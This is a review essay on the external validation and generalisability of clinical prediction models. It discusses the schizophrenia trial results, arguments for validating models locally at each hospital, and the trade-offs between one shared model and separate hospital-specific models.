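There is less evidence on who carries out the tests. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* reviewed 78 validation articles and found only one whose title indicated that independent researchers had done the work, though titles are a poor guide to this. Independent teams do face obstacles. Only 37 of the 109 articles sampled by Arshi and colleagues presented the final model, so outsiders could not have tested most of the other models without the developers' help. Collins and colleagues add that journals prefer new models to tests of old ones, and that developers are less likely to publish a test in which their own model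 does badly. They consider publication bias almost certain but do not estimate its size.

Published external validations are often weak. Sperrin and colleagues cite a review of covid-19 models in which 35 external validations had a high risk of bias because of their participants or data. Of the 90 apparent external validations from 2021 that Alpers and Westphal read in full, only 56% specified what kind of transfer they were testing. Many validations also leave out calibration. In *Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy*, the few validations that checked calibration found poor slopes, although most of the models had seemed to discriminate adequately.

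Developers therefore cannot rely on someone else to discover later where their model fails.

### What does it cost to repair a model site by site?

Ploddi and colleagues argue that a model built to generalise would work in new populations without adjustment, which would save the work of updating it later. This could save a lot of work. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. If 5% of patients have the outcome, each hospital needs at least 2,000 to 4,000 patients. A hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a year would take two to four years to collect them, and a hundred such hospitals would need at least 200,000 patients in total.

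In practice, developers can spare hospitals only part of this work. The methods in the previous section rarely removed differences in baseline risk, so most hospitals would still have to check calibration. With good development, a hospital is more likely to need a new intercept than a new model.

### A test in five schizophrenia trials

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model built in one clinical trial works in another. They used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with four-week results for 1,513 patients. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode of illness, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. All five used the same symptom scale and collected similar information at the start.

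The models predicted remission at four weeks from 217 predictors, including symptom scores, psychiatric history, blood tests and treatment. Chekroud and colleagues fitted them by elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and can remove predictors. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the proportion classified correctly among patients with remission and the proportion classified correctly among those without, and is 0.5 by chance.

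| Patients used for testing | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Same trial, by cross-validation | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| A different trial | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| An omitted trial, after building on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The last row is internal-external cross-validation with trials as the clusters. With this method, a team with all five trials would have learned during development that its model was barely better than chance in a new trial, whereas a team with one trial would have had only the 0.60. Pooling did not solve the problem, though, since models built from four trials performed no better on average than models built from one.

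Much of the failure was ordinary overfitting. The total fall was 0.18, from 0.72 to 0.54, and 0.12 of it occurred within the same trial. This is unsurprising with 217 predictors and between 99 and 481 patients per trial. The within-trial cross-validated estimate of 0.60 is probably slightly too high as well, because the researchers used the same cross-validation to choose the best of 400 settings. The loss from moving between trials may therefore be smaller than the remaining 0.06.

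Differences in baseline risk could also have contributed. Remission ranged from 24% in older adults to 47% in first-episode patients, and balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off that turns a predicted risk into a yes or no. A model could rank patients in a new trial correctly but place too many on one side of the cut-off. Baseline risk is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern was similar for the percentage change in symptoms, which needs no cut-off.

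Other researchers have had more success in the same illness. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models built in 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Each group's model for remission at three months had a balanced accuracy between 0.64 and 0.66 in the other group. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, a model with 33 informative predictors generalised after training on only 384 patients. When many uninformative predictors were added, the model did not generalise even after training on 1,414 patients. The choice of predictors, which is easiest to change during development, may therefore explain part of the poor result in the five trials.

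### Is local usefulness a better aim?

In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should ask whether a model is useful in a particular hospital, not whether it works everywhere. They imagine a model that helps Hospital A prevent outbreaks of a contagious bowel infection but fails at Hospital B, which lacks Hospital A's programme for controlling antibiotic use. Hospital A has no reason to stop using a model that works on its own new patients.

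They also argue that local practices often contain useful information, which a model meant to work everywhere cannot use. Suppose Hospital A gives an antibiotic only to the sickest quarter of its patients, while Hospital B gives it to half, regardless of how ill they are. The overall risk of infection is 10% in both hospitals.

| | Risk with the antibiotic | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 22% | 6% |
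| Hospital B | 10% | 10% |
| One model fitted to equal numbers from both | 14% | 7.6% |

The shared model is wrong for every group. Leaving the antibiotic out of the model would give everyone a risk of 10%, which is right for Hospital B but prevents Hospital A from identifying its high-risk patients. Separate models would be right in both hospitals.

This is a good argument against insisting on one formula for all hospitals, but it does not show that developers should ignore other hospitals. In the story, Hospital B adopts the model because it has heard of Hospital A's success. The developers could have found the problem before then by using data from several hospitals with and without such a programme. They could then have restricted the model to hospitals with a programme, or included the programme as a predictor that changes the effect of the antibiotic. Two hospitals would not be enough,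 because they might differ in many other ways.

Futoma and colleagues accept much of this. They want developers to understand how, when and why a model works. They acknowledge that data from many centres may make models more generalisable and are needed to check whether a model works in a new institution. They also expect any model in clinical use to keep working on future patients at its own hospital.

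Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues in the Stanford HAI article *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that models with purely biological inputs and outcomes should work everywhere, but models of hospital operations, such as those predicting readmission, need not. For operational models, he wants hospitals to share "recipes" for building and testing local models rather than the models themselves.

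The distinction is helpful but too simple. Takada and colleagues tested heart failure models that used mostly personal and biological predictors, yet the models' calibration varied widely between English general practices. Even when predictors are biological, people measure them, doctors decide when to record a diagnosis, and treatment changes the risk.

### Could repeated local checks replace external validation?

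Youssef, Pencina, Shah and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They argue that developers' results describe other patients at an earlier time, no matter how many hospitals they study. A hospital needs to know how the model performs on its own patients now, and whether its staff respond to the predictions in a way that helps.

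They propose that each hospital should:

1. Test the model on its own past records, if it has suitable ones.
2. Run the model in "silent mode", recording predictions without using them in care and comparing them with what happens.
3. Adjust the model using these local data.
4. Repeat the validation after the model comes into use, and update the model when performance falls.

The case for examining generalisability after development is particularly strong for changes over time. Developers can look for trends in old records, but they cannot test a model on patients given a treatment that does not yet exist. Futoma and colleagues give the example of a gentler way of ventilating intensive care patients, which improved survival and would therefore affect how well older models perform. Evidence from development goes out of date, and developers need later data to find out when.

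Local checks have limits. Small hospitals may not have enough outcomes, as the calculation of 2,000 to 4,000 patients shows. Adjusting a model with a small amount of local data does not always help, although Youssef and colleagues think it can be valuable. In the covid-19 example, correcting the intercept with 100 patients would usually have made predictions worse. Checking a model in silent mode also means waiting for the outcomes, which takes ten years if the model predicts ten-year risk.

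Checks on a model's performance can mislead once doctors act on its predictions. This may be one reason why *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 article on predictive AI, warns that validation after deployment has its own difficulties. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves that risk. The next check finds that only 10% had the outcome, so the model appears to predict twice the true risk. If the hospital lowers the predictions to 10%, doctors may stop giving the treatment, and the risk will return to 20%.

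A hospital also has to decide which model to try first. Results from many hospitals, gathered during development, would help it avoid spending months on a model that is likely to fail. Local checks can replace a single external validation as the basis for trusting a model in one hospital, but they come too late to guide that choice.

### Can developers judge their own model?

Developers choose the clusters, the predictors and the measures of performance, and they benefit if the results look good. They can try several ways of grouping hospitals and report only the one that gives the best results. Even honest developers may repeat a mistake in every cluster, such as defining the outcome in a way that no ordinary hospital could reproduce.

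Developers can make selective reporting harder by registering their analysis in advance, as Chekroud and colleagues did, reporting the result for every cluster, and publishing the full model so that others can test it. These measures do not provide an independent judgement, and Collins and colleagues prefer independent investigators for later external validations. Since independent tests are rare, the objection is a good reason to encourage them, but it does not justify developers looking at fewer places.

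The available clusters may also resemble each other more than they resemble the places where people will use the model. Hospitals that contribute to research databases tend to have good records and similar equipment.

Because of this, bad results are more informative than good ones. The schizophrenia trials followed careful protocols, and ordinary clinics would differ from one another much more than these trials did. A model that fails when moved between such similar trials is unlikely to do better in ordinary care, but success would have shown only that it works in trials of that kind. Developers with similar clusters can therefore still detect some failures.

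### One general model or many local ones?

Sperrin and colleagues accept that requiring a model to apply broadly reduces its performance in particular settings. This requirement may also be unfair if the model does worst for patients who are already poorly served. Ploddi and colleagues add that very diverse development data can make a model perform badly in a new population. In the antibiotic example, combining the two hospitals' data produced a formula that suited neither hospital.

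Separate models also have drawbacks. If 100 hospitals each refit their model every year, there will be 500 versions after five years. Someone has to record which data and predictors went into each version, and find every affected version when an error is discovered. A patient who moves between hospitals could receive two different risk estimates from the same test results. Small hospitals would also struggle to find enough patients to build a model. The foot-ulcer model needed at least 453 people, even with only three predictors.

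As a compromise, hospitals can share the coefficients and set their own intercepts, or developers can include a characteristic of the hospital as a predictor. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, where 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. They suggest that developers consider the type of centre as a predictor. A new hospital could then use the model without first collecting outcomes, if it fits one of the types.

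Comparing hospitals during development helps in choosing between these options. Local models are easiest to justify when the coefficients vary and no one knows why, at least for hospitals with enough data.

### Examining, requiring and demanding a second dataset

Some of the dispute arises because authors are arguing about different things:

- **Examining generalisability** means measuring how performance varies between settings and reporting the results, good or bad.
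- **Requiring generalisability** means accepting a model only if it performs well across many settings.
- **Demanding an external dataset** means refusing to publish a development study unless it also tests the model in separate data.

Futoma and colleagues mainly oppose requiring broad generalisability. A model for one hospital can be useful without it, while a company that sells a model to hundreds of hospitals should have to show that it works in more than a few of them. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 article on models for surgical patients, similarly recommends matching the amount of validation to where a model will be used and how serious the consequences are, with no universal minimum.

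Collins and colleagues oppose requiring an external dataset in every development paper, but they strongly favour examining generalisability through internal-external cross-validation. They would leave external validation to later studies with a specific target population. If the data contain several clusters, a journal that wants evidence from other settings could ask for results from each one. Otherwise, it could ask the authors to limit their claims to the development population.

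Some disagreement remains, because Chekroud and colleagues advise scepticism about any model without an independent validation sample, whereas Collins and colleagues think that a large, representative development sample and sound internal validation may be enough at first. The schizophrenia trials do not resolve this, because they were small for models with 217 predictors and so did not meet those conditions. Few published studies seem to come close to meeting them. Only 27 of the 109 development articles sampled by Arshi and colleagues reported any internal validation, so it is safer to start out sceptical of a typical paper.

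Researchers also disagree about how much local accuracy to give up for consistency. They can measure the loss, but whether it is worth accepting depends on how much harm errors would cause and to which patients. A large teaching hospital might reasonably prefer its own model, while a health service responsible for many small hospitals might prefer one that does not perform very poorly at any of them.

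Arshi and colleagues want researchers to evaluate existing models instead of building more, whereas Shah's proposal would lead many hospitals to build their own. The better policy depends on whether a local model improves enough on a shared one with a local intercept to justify the cost of maintaining it. The answer may differ between large and small hospitals.
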